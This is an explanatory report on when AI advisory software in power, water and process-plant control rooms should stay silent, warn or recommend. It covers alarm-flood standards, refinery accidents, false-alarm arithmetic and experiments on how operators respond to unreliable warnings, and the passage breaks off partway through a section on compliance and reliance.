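# When AI decision aids in utility control rooms should recommend, warn, or stay silent

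## What an advisory system does in a control room

An advisory system is software, now usually built on artificial intelligence (AI), that informs or advises the people who run a power grid, a water network or an industrial plant. It reads the same measurements as they do but does not control the equipment. It can stay silent, warn that something may be wrong, or recommend an action. Unneeded interruptions distract operators, silence about a fault can let it grow, and bad advice can lead a competent person to make matters worse. Engineers and psychologists studied these trade-offs in alarms and autopilots long before utilities began trying large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in their control rooms.

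### The room and the people in it

An operator is the person in the control room who monitors the grid, network or plant and is responsible for acting on it. The electricity industry also uses the word for companies, as in "transmission system operator", but "grid company" is clearer for those. *Control Room of the Future* (Goodwin, Vered and colleagues, 2026) describes the two rooms from which the Australian Energy Market Operator runs the power system of the country's east and south. Each room has two operators on shift, and a permanent video link joins the rooms. Every desk has seven screens, a telephone with speed-dial buttons and a small extra screen for logged events. The researchers counted 28 applications in the training scenarios, 10 to 12 of them in heavy use, and found little integration between different suppliers' software. They also recorded two staff members wearing eye-tracking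 glasses. In one recording, one of them spent about two and a half minutes looking into an alarm, going from the alarm list to a network diagram, then to the market system and the live measurements. An advisory system that only adds another window makes that search longer.

Operators receive measurements through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), a system that collects readings from instruments in the field and carries commands back. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, takes in data from hundreds of thousands of points every four seconds, according to its *Markets & Operations* page. Some readings are missing or wrong, so a program called a state estimator fits them to a model of the network, typically every 10 to 30 seconds, and identifies the bad ones, as *Real Time Grid Management* explains. Contingency analysis then uses the result to calculate what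 would happen if particular lines, transformers or generators failed. North American reliability standards require such an assessment every 30 minutes, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). A grid operator therefore spends much of a shift on possible problems, most of which never happen.

When a problem does need a remedy, operators have several options. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), written from inside the French grid company RTE, explains that its operators can change how lines connect at a substation to reroute power, alter the output of power plants, cut consumption by a few percent, or use batteries. They mostly found a working combination by hand, thinking of a candidate from experience and trying it in a simulator. Operators also take many of their actions by telephone. *Being in Control* (Svensson,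 2025) reports that Nordic grid companies long activated one class of balancing reserve by phone and are now automating this. Svensson's studies indicate that a more volatile grid has shifted operators' work from monitoring towards action, while experts expect automation to make it more passive again. To maintain their skills, PJM's operators train eight weeks a year, according to PJM's *What Happens in the Control Room*.

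A water operator watches reservoir levels, flows, pressures, pumps and chlorine. The operator starts and stops pumps, moves valves and sends out crews. Tanks may hold hours of supply, so a pump failure at noon may not matter until the evening. But sensors are sparse, and the first sign of a burst main may be a slight dip in pressure or a customer's phone call.

A refinery or chemical works has thousands of instruments in a small area. Automatic controllers hold temperatures, pressures and levels at set values. The operator supervises the controllers, changes the set values and talks by radio to colleagues walking the site. A disturbance in one unit can reach the next within minutes.

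These differences affect how far software can advise. A grid has a good physical model that a program can use to test a proposed action. Models of water networks are often poorer because leaks and half-closed valves go unrecorded. A plant's behaviour drifts as its catalysts age and its raw materials vary.

### One line, three outputs

Current heats a power line, making it stretch and sag towards whatever is beneath it. How much the line can carry therefore depends on the weather and on how long the load lasts. PJM's transmission operations manual (2026) gives each line a normal rating for continuous use, long-term and short-term emergency ratings, which are the same by default, and a still higher "load dump" rating.

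When the actual flow on a line exceeds its normal rating, PJM's operators have 15 minutes to correct it without disconnecting customers. Above the emergency rating, they usually have the same 15 minutes but may order load shedding (disconnecting customers). Above the load dump rating, they have 5 minutes. If contingency analysis shows that the failure of another element would push a line past an emergency rating, they have 30 minutes to remove the danger.

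Operators sometimes have to take the last step on this list, shedding load. On June 16, 2026, a wildfire caused lines in Nevada to overload, and RC West, the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, ordered load shedding because it feared cascading failures. CAISO's *RC West Oversight Committee* (2026) presentation records load shedding again on August 1, when wildfires affected lines in the Pacific Northwest.

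In this invented example, a line has a normal rating of 1,000 megavolt-amperes (MVA, the unit PJM uses to rate its lines) and an emergency rating of 1,150 MVA. At 15:00 on a hot day it carries 940 MVA, and the flow is rising by 4 MVA a minute. If nothing changes, the flow will pass the normal rating at 15:15 and the emergency rating shortly before 15:53.

Silence means the advisory system does not interrupt the operator, though its forecast may remain on a page the operator can open. Silence may be the right choice, for example, if demand will level off at 980, or if the operator has already arranged for a generator to start at 15:10 and needs no reminder.

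A warning interrupts the operator to report that something may be wrong, without suggesting an action. Here it might be a message that the line will probably exceed its normal rating at about 15:15. This gives the operator a quarter of an hour more to find a remedy than a limit alarm would.

A recommendation names one or more actions. In this case, it might be to lower plant X's output by 150 megawatts and raise plant Y's by the same amount, which should reduce the flow at 15:30 from 1,060 to 970. The operator then has to check a remedy instead of finding one, which may take less time or only appear to.

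The system can also move between these outputs, staying silent at 15:00, warning at 15:05 and recommending at 15:10 if the operator has done nothing. Moving to a more intrusive output is an escalation, and so is passing the matter from one person to another. Waiting can help because forecasts become more certain as an overload approaches, but it leaves less time to act. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) describe this trade-off in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, for which they listened to operators at the Dutch-German grid company TenneT think aloud as they worked.

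### Alarms and protection

Two other systems monitor the same line. The alarm system compares a measurement with a limit engineers set in advance and sounds an alarm when the measurement crosses it. An alarm means that a measured condition needs a timely response from the operator. In the example, if the limit is the normal rating, the alarm sounds at 15:15 regardless of the forecast or whether the operator is already handling the problem.

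Protection equipment acts without the operator. Relays at the ends of a power line measure current and voltage and open the circuit breakers, in a fraction of a second if there is a short circuit. Many grids also have remedial action schemes, which automatically reduce generation or disconnect customers when a line or generator fails. Process plants have safety systems that shut down a unit when a reading passes a critical value, and pumping stations have interlocks that stop a pump from running dry.

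Protection limits damage, but it does not keep the service running. When relays disconnect an overloaded line, its power shifts to neighbouring lines and may overload those too. An advisory system helps the operator act before the relays trip. On a grid, that time can be fairly long. PJM expects a line to carry its load dump rating for at least 15 minutes without tripping. The system's benefit is what it gives the operator beyond the plain alarm. If it fails, alarms and protection should work as they did before it was installed. A utility that removes alarms because the new software duplicates them loses that fallback.

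### The errors

Counting errors requires a definition of "problem". For the line, it might be a flow above the normal rating within the next 30 minutes if nobody acts. Without "if nobody acts", a good warning would count as false whenever an operator heeded it and prevented the overload. Under this definition, there are four possible results.

| | There is a problem | There is no problem |
|---|---|---|
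| The system signals (warning or recommendation) | Hit | False alarm |
| The system is silent | Miss | Correct silence |

"False alarm" is the standard term even when the signal comes from an advisory system rather than the alarm system. The hit rate is the share of real problems that the system signals, and the false alarm rate is the share of normal situations that it signals as problems.

Both rates are conditional on the true state of the grid, which the operator must infer from a message or a quiet screen. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the probability that there is a real problem when the system has signalled one. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the probability that there is no problem when the system is silent. Where real problems are rare, a system with a high hit rate and a low false alarm rate can still have a poor PPV.

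Three further terms describe the operator's behavior. Compliance is taking the action a signal indicates. Reliance is taking no action while the system is silent. Either can be sensible, depending on how good the system is. Automation bias is giving an automated aid more weight than the available evidence supports. It leads to commission errors, where the operator follows wrong advice, and omission errors, where the operator misses a problem because the aid did not flag it.

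A system can correctly detect a problem but recommend the wrong action. The table has no cell for this error, and a simple tally of detections would count it as a hit. For example, raising plant Y's output may relieve the first line but overload a second, or plant X may be unable to change its output in time. Marot and colleagues point out that operators can switch a line quickly, while starting up generation can take hours, and that tools that examine a single snapshot leave operators to work out the later consequences.

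Language models make this error harder to spot. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) describes models that produce plausible figures that break the physical laws governing the grid. The models present wrong figures as confidently as right ones, so an operator cannot tell them apart without running a proper calculation. The paper proposes using the language model to interpret requests and explain results, a trusted solver to do the arithmetic, and a separate check to determine whether the operator sees a number.

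That keeps false figures off the screen, but it does not guarantee a fix. In one test, an agent built on this principle repaired 17 of 39 cases in which a failure would have pushed the grid past its limits, and it reduced total violations by 52.3%. In the other 22 cases, an accurate output would have to report the problem and state that the system had found no complete fix, which is closer to a warning than a recommendation.

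### Systems in use and on trial

Few grid companies have described AI tools that recommend actions to operators in daily work. TenneT has deployed one, GridOptions, which proposes ways to prevent overloads up to a day ahead. Koster and colleagues count it among the first of its kind. Their own design, in which the operator and software would refine a plan together, is a prototype.

The best-documented use of language models is in planning maintenance outages in California. At the end of 2025 the chief executive of the grid company CAISO still called it a pilot (Mainzer (2025), in *ISO 2025 Year in Review*). Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, says it was live in production by the following year. That status rests on his account, and he is a senior vice president at OATI, the supplier. Each night the software analyses more than 500 requests for the next day's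 outages in under eight minutes. One component answers reviewers' questions about procedures, which in this report's terms is silence with information on request. Another monitors critical outages and alerts staff to emerging concerns, which is a warning.

The reported gains are in speed and convenience. Khuhro gives no figures for how often the alerts are right or what they miss. In Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, a member of the project said the pilot was "not really doing predictions". The pilot's main users are reviewers preparing for the days ahead, who have more time to check an answer than an operator with 15 minutes to relieve a line.

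Tools closer to the live desk are less mature. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that works with utilities, has an online demonstration of its alarm assistant, aLLarMa. A user types a question about the alarms at a single substation and gets a table and an explanation, which is longer for novices and shorter for experts. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) lists "basic suggested actions" among this year's additions, so a tool that at first explained alarms has started to recommend actions too. EPRI also states that the design eliminates hallucinations (invented answers), but the slides include no measurements to support this.

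eGridGPT is a research system from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), formerly NREL. In the original report, NREL proposed that it study procedures, suggest actions and test them in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid, before the operator decides. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) describes the operator's work as a chain from monitoring and alarms through simulation to operating instructions and control, and places such tools along it. The laboratory has since added an alarm dashboard. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, presents the dashboard and lists hurdles, including confidentiality agreements that keep grid data out of training and rare situations that are new to a model. GridMind, which Argonne National Laboratory offers as a "co-pilot" for operators, is also a research system.

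Water utilities have longer experience with software that only warns. CANARY, a free program from the US Environmental Protection Agency and Sandia National Laboratories, compares readings such as chlorine and conductivity with their recent pattern and flags departures, leaving the operator to find the cause. Many utilities routinely use leak-detection software that does much the same with flow and pressure.

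Refineries and chemical plants have run optimisation programs in an "open-loop" or advisory mode for decades. The program calculates and recommends better set values, and the operator decides whether to enter them. Many plants later closed the loop and let the software write the values itself, so it was no longer an advisory system.

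## How too many alarms affect operators

Even before an advisory system is added, alarms interrupt control room operators, sometimes hundreds of times an hour. Every alarm should require a timely response, but many don't. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, describes Kragt and Bonten's 1983 study of a fertiliser plant, where only 7% of alarms led operators to act.

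### Where the alarms come from

Some unnecessary alarms come from badly chosen limits. Engineers tend to set limits for normal running, often in the rush before a new plant opens. When the plant shuts down for maintenance, the operator expects low flow in an idle pipe, but the alarm sounds anyway.

Other alarms sound repeatedly. Suppose a tank's high-level alarm is set at 80% and the surface ripples between 79.8% and 80.2%. The alarm can sound dozens of times in an hour although nothing in the tank has changed. Engineers call this chattering and have simple ways to prevent it. A deadband lets the alarm clear only once the level has dropped to, say, 78%. A short delay keeps a brief ripple from setting it off.

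The biggest bursts of alarms start with a single fault or action. Most alarm systems give each measurement its own alarm, so when a pump stops, the operator may get alarms for low flow, low pressure downstream, a rising level upstream and a falling temperature in the next vessel. All four are correct and have the same cause. In Chemical Processing's *When Alarms Stop Warning and Start Failing*, the human factors engineer David Strobhar describes an operator on a crude oil unit who switched on an automatic control program at the start of a shift. There were 230 alarms in the next five minutes and 290 in the five minutes after that. The rate peaked at 340 in five minutes, half an hour into the event. There was no major accident, but the event ruined the catalyst in a downstream unit.

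Strobhar, whose firm reviews alarm systems, estimates that 40% to 50% of alarms on units that have never had a review need no action or duplicate another alarm. He says people keep them because they fear removing one they will later need. He also blames a habit of tracing every alarm to the worst imaginable outcome. For example, people assume that a high level in one vessel will lead to a destroyed compressor and a fire, although the compressor would trip long before that. As a result, too many alarms get top priority, and the priorities no longer help the operator choose which alarm to handle first.

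### The published limits

Three documents set the usual targets for alarm load. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published the oldest, EEMUA 191, in 1999. This guide is now in its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024). The American standard is ISA-18.2, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). The international standard, IEC 62682, was developed from the American one. Its second edition, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), made only minor technical changes, based on the 2016 American text.

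The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) compiles the figures, with the EEMUA figures taken from the third edition (2013). Where the documents differ, the table gives the stricter ISA and IEC target.

| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
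| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a day or so | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. As a working definition, it begins when more than ten arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. Like a deadband, the gap between the two thresholds keeps one long flood from counting as several short ones.

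The target of one alarm in ten minutes is meant to give the operator time to assess the situation, correct it and watch the measurement recover before taking on the next alarm. Emerson, which supplies control systems, notes that the targets in all three documents rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees. Nobody derived the ten-minute figure from an experiment. The IChemE Safety Centre adds that its table suits large process plants with a central control room, and that other industries should adjust it. A water company with two hundred unstaffed pumping stations therefore has even less reason to treat the figures as exact.

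Many consoles exceed the target alarm rate. A survey of 37 consoles by the Abnormal Situation Management consortium found an average of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes during normal operation, with a median of 1.77, according to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* A British government study reported five, with average monthly peaks of 31 to 50 at 95% of its consoles.

Averages also hide alarm floods, as Chemical Engineering points out. A console that receives 72 alarms in a 12-hour shift averages one every ten minutes, even if 60 of them arrive together.

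### Two refinery floods

On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, about five hours after an electrical storm had upset the plant. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up behind it. Two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, according to the investigation report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

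The alarms were one of several causes. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. The screens gave no overview of the process. A shorter alarm list might have given the operators time to notice that liquid was entering a vessel and not leaving it, though it would not have corrected the valve's false reading.

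A similar alarm flood preceded the fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, on 20 September 2022. Vessels overfilled during a series of disturbances, and two employees released the contents of one to the ground. The vapour ignited, and the fire killed them. *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*, from the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reports 3,712 alarms over nearly 12 hours and concludes that they contributed to delays and errors. AIHA (2024), an association of occupational health specialists, reports that 281 alarms came in the worst ten minutes.

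That flood exposed a weakness in the usual measures. Twelve hours is 1.7% of a 30-day month, so a month with such a flood and no others would miss the 1% target but stay out of the "poor" column. The CSB has asked ISA to add targets for each flood's duration, number of alarms and peak alarm rate (*Board Action Report*, 2025). The CSB's *Status Change Summary* reports that the refinery now analyses floods daily and monthly, and that staff review each case in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

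### Where performance falls

The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of plant operating companies and automation suppliers, wanted to know whether the published limits were right. It commissioned two studies from Louisiana State University, which Strobhar and Craig Harvey describe in *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*

In the first study, engineering and construction management students ran a simulated pipeline for ten minutes at a time and received 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms. Their response time was unaffected by the number of alarms up to ten, but at 20 they were significantly slower. The slowdown was smaller when the screen grouped alarms by priority instead of listing them in order of arrival. The students kept up with the important alarms by neglecting the minor ones.

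The first study's sessions lasted only ten minutes, and a third of the alarms were high priority, far more than a well-designed plant would produce. The second study therefore tested working refinery operators and pipeline controllers in 60-minute sessions, using the mix that the guidance recommends of 5% high, 15% medium and 80% low priority alarms. The rates were 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms in ten minutes. They averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, when a queue began to form. They still responded to high and medium priority alarms about as fast as before, because they again let the low priority ones wait.

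The arithmetic is consistent with alarms queuing. When 30 alarms arrive in ten minutes, an operator has 20 seconds for each, so one who needs 26 seconds per alarm and handles them one at a time falls behind. When 15 arrive in ten minutes and each takes 19 seconds, the operator needs less than five minutes, about half the time available.

Operators would normally spend the other half on telephone calls, routine adjustments and watching the process, but the experiment left those tasks out. Thirty is therefore a ceiling for someone who only handles alarms. Strobhar and Harvey call the published limits conservative, which is fair for alarm handling alone, but they also warn that an alarm rate means little without knowing what else the operator has to do. Their article reports response times but doesn't give sample sizes or say whether operators found the right cause.

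The professionals also repeated part of the students' test. With ten alarms, the two groups performed about equally, but with 20, the professionals were about twice as fast. A trial of a new alarm display on a quiet afternoon might not reveal that difference.

Grouping alarms by priority helped the professionals less than it had helped the students, although 80% of the professionals preferred it. The mix of alarms may explain this, since sorting by priority does little when few alarms are urgent. The professionals faced one or two high-priority alarms among 30 in ten minutes, whereas the students had faced three or four among only ten in the same time.

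### Fewer alarms, same flaring

A later study by the same consortium tested whether shortening the alarm list improves what happens in the plant. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021) describes how 11 working operators from a Canadian ethylene plant used a detailed simulator of their own process. In each scenario, a refrigeration compressor tripped, and the operator had to isolate the plant by closing valves and stopping pumps while excess gas burned off at the flare. During this work, one valve stayed open although the screen showed it as closed, and the operator had to find it.

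The researchers varied the number of alarms and the amount of manual work. The alarm system produced either about 250 alarms or about five, when its logic took account of the compressor trip. The operator carried out the shutdown either by hand, in about 120 moves, or with an automatic sequence that left the operator about eight. Each operator worked through all four combinations in random order, with a different faulty valve each time, and then rated the workload on a standard questionnaire. The simulator added up the gas flared from the first alarm until the operator identified the fault.

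Operators reported a substantially lower workload with five alarms than with 250, yet the plant flared about the same amount. The automatic sequence lowered both workload and flaring. The article concludes that both techniques improve performance, but its flaring results support that conclusion only for the automation.

The hidden fault may explain this. With 245 alarms removed, operators still had no indication that the valve's reading was wrong, whereas removing more than 100 manual steps freed them to look for the fault. The design may also have understated the benefit of the shorter list, because the operators knew in advance that a valve would fail and were looking for a problem they might have forgotten about in a real alarm flood. With only 11 people, a modest effect on flaring could also easily go unnoticed. Still, the result distinguishes between making operators feel less burdened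 and making a plant run better, which sellers of alarm software tend to conflate.

### What a shorter list leaves out

Stanton and colleagues had argued well before this that cutting alarms can do harm, because operators also use the alarm list to follow how a disturbance develops. A signal that calls for no action may still help them find the cause, and if the software removes it, they have to look for the same information elsewhere.

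A 1989 study by Sanquist and Fujita compared a conventional alarm display with one that coloured alarms by urgency and removed 80% of them. With the shorter list, operators took more control actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control. Sanquist and Fujita suggested that the extra work might reflect better diagnosis. A 1985 study by Baker and colleagues also failed to show that logical alarm reduction improved performance.

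Reducing alarms raises the share of messages that matter and also slows the flow. To separate these effects, Stanton and colleagues then asked 45 volunteers to sort messages from a real power plant into targets and non-targets while also comparing rotated shapes. Targets made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the messages, and a message arrived every one, four or eight seconds. The score combined correct and false detections.

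The share of targets made no significant difference, but the speed of the messages did. People detected targets less well at one message a second than at the two slower rates, which did not differ from each other. The researchers concluded that a list with many irrelevant messages does little harm if the operator has time to read it, and that designers should focus on defining alarms well and presenting them better.

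That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Each combination of share and speed had only five participants, none of them control-room staff, so the experiment could have missed a real effect of the share. Even the slowest condition presented 75 messages in ten minutes, more than twice the rate at which professionals in the pipeline and refinery study began to fall behind. The tasks also differ, because sorting a message takes a click and handling an alarm may take a phone call. Most importantly, the irrelevant messages were only distractors, so while the experiment can show that they did little damage, it could not test whether they help anyone understand a fault.

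The evidence that cutting alarms loses information therefore comes mostly from Sanquist and Fujita, whose display changed its colours as well as its length. The claim is still plausible. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) reports that companies trying to meet EEMUA 191 may have to cut alarms by a factor of ten, and that they struggle to do so without weakening operators' understanding of the plant. Strobhar disagrees, based on his experience. He reports that none of the alarm-related incidents he has examined happened because an alarm was missing, while excess alarms have cost plants millions.

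Both sides can be right about different alarms. Deleting an exact duplicate loses no information. An alarm that needs no action but helps with diagnosis should make no sound but stay on a page the operator can open.

### What an AI layer can do with a flood

Software between the alarm system and the operator can group, rank or suppress alarms. Engineers have long done all three with fixed rules, and the current EEMUA guide has chapters on grouping and suppression. An AI model can instead learn from past records which alarms tend to occur together and in what order, and a language model can summarise a group in a sentence.

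Grouping puts alarms with a common cause under one heading. When relays disconnect a power line, for example, the operator may get alarms for the relays, the open breakers, the lost voltage and an overload on a neighbouring line. A model could reasonably group all of these under "line disconnected", but the overload, the only one that needs action within minutes, would then be at the bottom of a collapsed list. Because alarms with the same cause can need different responses, a grouping tool should keep visible any alarm that needs separate action.

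Ranking reorders alarms without removing any, so its mistakes are easier to undo. The professionals in the simulator already ranked alarms for themselves when the priorities were sound, so a learned ranking is more useful where half the list is marked top priority. But if the model learns importance from which alarms operators responded to in the past, it will give a low rank to the alarms they missed because they were overloaded.

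Suppressing alarms gives operators the most relief but is also the riskiest option. In the ethylene study, logic tied to a known event, the compressor trip, cut the alarms from 250 to five, and engineers can check such a rule before anyone uses it. A learned model estimates whether an alarm is only a consequence of another problem, and it can be wrong. If it relies on a false reading that a valve is closed, it might classify the flow measured beyond that valve as an instrument error and hide the only clue that the reading is wrong. Stanton and colleagues raised the same concern when they asked how much confidence an operator could place in the automatic alarm analysis of their day. At a minimum, the operator should be able to see the full list of alarms and which ones the software has hidden.

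None of the experiments described above tested a learned layer, but a utility can start evaluating one with its own records. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests recalculating the past month's or year's alarm figures as if a proposed change had already been in place, and the same method works for an AI model. Besides counting the alarms the model would have removed, engineers should identify the alarms the operator needed in each past alarm flood and check whether the model would have left them visible. Simulator tests are needed to find out whether operators then handle the disturbance better, and the ethylene result is a reason not to assume the outcome.

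The layer's own messages add to the load. If it sends five summaries while the 250 original alarms still sound, the operator gets 255 signals. Even in quiet periods, a console that averages two alarms every ten minutes is at the limit of the acceptable range, and one advisory warning every ten minutes would put it over. Each warning also takes time to check, and four searches as long as the one in the Australian eye-tracking recording would fill ten minutes. If many of the warnings prove false, operators begin to respond to them less.

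A utility can limit warnings with an attention budget, but it has to count them first. IEC 62682 covers alarms that reach the operator through the control system. A warning in a supplier's separate window may never enter the alarm statistics, so a monthly report can show that a console is meeting its alarm target while its operator gets 50% more interruptions than the report counts.

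## How operators respond to warnings that are often false

Every warning from an advisory system interrupts someone, so how useful the warnings are depends on how often they are right. When real problems are rare, as in a well-run utility, most warnings can be false even if the system is accurate.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose an advisory system checks a water network for burst mains every five minutes, and 1 check in 10,000 occurs during a real burst. Suppose also that the system has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Over a million checks, or about nine and a half years of operation, it would correctly warn of a burst about 95 times, miss about 5, and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

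| | Burst | No burst |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 95 | 9,999 |
| Silence | 5 | 989,901 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 warnings are real, so the PPV is about 0.9%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly. It converts the probability of a warning given a burst into the probability of a burst given a warning, using the base rate, which here is the share of checks with a real burst:

PPV = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

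= (0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0094

The control room gets nearly three false warnings a day and a real one about every five weeks. Detecting every burst would raise the share of warnings that are real (the PPV) only to 1%. To make half the warnings real, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.0095%, roughly a hundredth of the current rate.

One simple way to get close is to warn only after two positive checks in a row. If the errors were independent, this would cut the false alarm rate to 0.01% and raise the PPV to 47%, but it would also delay warnings by five minutes and lower the hit rate to 90%. A fouled sensor is usually still fouled five minutes later, so the real gain would be smaller.

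The same detector's PPV also changes with how common bursts are. If a hard frost makes bursts ten times as common, the PPV rises to almost 9%. On a test set in which half the cases are bursts, it would be 99%. A utility therefore has to calculate the PPV from its own base rate rather than rely on a figure from another network or a supplier's demonstration.

### Nineteen false alerts in twenty

In a pilot from January 2008 to June 2010, Cincinnati's water utility ran CANARY, a free detection program, on readings from 15 monitoring stations in its pipe network. Operators investigated the alerts around the clock. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Water Security Initiative* (2014) reports 154 alerts in the first month and 19 in the last, after engineers had improved the sensors and the software's settings.

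Reviewers identified 49 real incidents of unusual water quality over the whole period. CANARY detected 69% of them, and they accounted for 5% of all alerts. None of the incidents was contamination, which the utility had installed the system to detect, so all the alerts were false as contamination warnings.

Operators nevertheless kept investigating alerts. By the end of the pilot, staff followed the response procedure 97% of the time. EPA calls this "compliance", meaning that they looked into the alert, whether or not they believed it. The median investigation took four and a half minutes. With the final settings, the system would have produced about 15 alerts a month, which was more than the planners had expected, but the utility found the number sustainable. Staff also said the investigations taught them about their network.

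These conditions were favourable, since staff received only one alert every other day, had a written procedure, and knew that a federal agency was evaluating the pilot. No live alert went through the full procedure, which took two to three hours in drills because someone had to visit the site. *Water Security Initiative* also covers only one utility. The journal article *Optimizing alert occurrence in the Cincinnati contamination warning system* warns that too many invalid alerts can undermine users' confidence and burden staff.

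### Four experiments with a simulated plant

People who have heard many false alarms may respond to the next one slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four laboratory experiments, with 256 students, that measured how the effect depends on positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true.

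The students worked in a simulated chemical plant. In one task, they calculated how much of a chemical to order. In the other, a container of finished product arrived about every ten seconds. A red light came on if the alarm system classified the container as faulty, and a green light came on if not. The students had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass.

The alarm system always had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%. The researchers varied only the share of faulty containers, from 5% to 81%, which raised the PPV from 0.1 to 0.9. Students practised on 100 containers with feedback, and then the researchers told them the true error counts. Students earned two points for each right decision and lost two for each wrong one, whether they missed a fault or reworked a good container.

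In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. At a PPV of 0.1 they ended up responding to about 16% of alarms, while at 0.7 and 0.9 they responded to nearly all. At the lower PPVs, the average response rate rose roughly in step with the PPV. That looks like probability matching, in which someone who expects 30% of alarms to be real responds to about 30% of them.

Probability matching is a poor strategy when operators have no way to tell true alarms from false ones. At a PPV of 0.3, someone who responds to a random 30% of alarms is right 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), while someone who ignores every alarm is right 70% of the time. If ignoring a true alarm is as bad as responding to a false one, the best policy is to respond to every alarm when the PPV is above one half and to none when it is below.

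Many students responded to nearly all alarms or almost none, a pattern the average concealed. Of the 35 who worked with a positive predictive value (PPV, the share of alarms that are true) of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to almost all. Most of those with mixed responses responded at a rate above the PPV. At the two highest PPVs, 16 of 21 students responded to nearly every alarm.

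*Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors*, by Schuler and Yang, has the same problem. It pools 68 data points from eight publications and finds that for each ten-point rise in PPV, the share of alarms people followed without checking rose by about eight points. This is consistent with probability matching, as Schuler and Yang note, but a group in which some people ignore every alarm and others respond to every alarm can produce the same line. The difference matters in a control room because with a divided crew, the response to a warning depends on who is on shift.

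Ignoring alarms was sensible in the first experiment only because the scoring penalized missed problems and needless responses equally. Where a missed leak does far more harm than a needless investigation, operators may be right to respond to warnings that are usually false.

The second experiment gave 80 students a button that revealed the true state of the container. Using it took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't work on their orders. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, students checked nearly all of them, and nobody in the low-PPV groups ignored 90% or more of the alarms. They made the right decision on 98% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 but on only 82% at 0.7, where they more often acted without checking.

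All this checking took time from other work. In the three groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less, students completed about 61 orders per session, compared with 75 in the first experiment. The penalty for reworking a good container was the same as for letting a faulty one through, yet many students accepted a 10% chance of the first error when the PPV was 0.9, while few accepted a 10% chance of the second when it was 0.1.

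In the third experiment, the researchers made each check cover two measurements instead of one, which took the 60 students about 14 seconds. The students checked slightly less often, but the pattern stayed the same. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton found similar persistence in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, where checking took little effort. Their 60 students opened a second window after about 97% of alarms, regardless of the mix of misses and false alarms.

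Giving students extra work changed how they responded to alarms more than making the check longer did. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students also had to operate valves in sequence to replace coolant. The 12 students who worked at a PPV of 0.1 now ignored most alarms, and three of them ignored more than 90%. Those at 0.7 mostly complied without checking. Checking was still the most common response only at 0.3 and 0.5.

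A quick way to check a warning may therefore protect against the cry-wolf effect in quiet periods but fail during a disturbance, when operators are busiest and real problems are most likely. The experiments also made checking easier than it is in a control room. The Australian operator with the eye-tracking glasses needed two and a half minutes rather than 14 seconds. The students' check was always correct, whereas the screen at Milford Haven showed the wrong valve position.

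When operators can't check whether a warning is true, and a miss would be much worse than a false alarm, Manzey and colleagues advise against letting operators choose whether to respond. They recommend either a firm rule to respond every time, as airlines have for collision-avoidance alerts, or graded warnings that show how likely the problem is. A firm rule works only if the response is safe even when the warning is false, so it might suit briefly slowing a pump but would not suit disconnecting a town's electricity.

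### Whether false alarms also spoil the silence

Joachim Meyer argued in 2004 that compliance (acting on a warning) and reliance (trusting the system's silence) should be independent. An operator deciding whether to act on a warning needs to consider only the probability that a warning is correct (the PPV), while the decision to trust silence depends only on the probability that silence is correct (the NPV). False alarms should therefore reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

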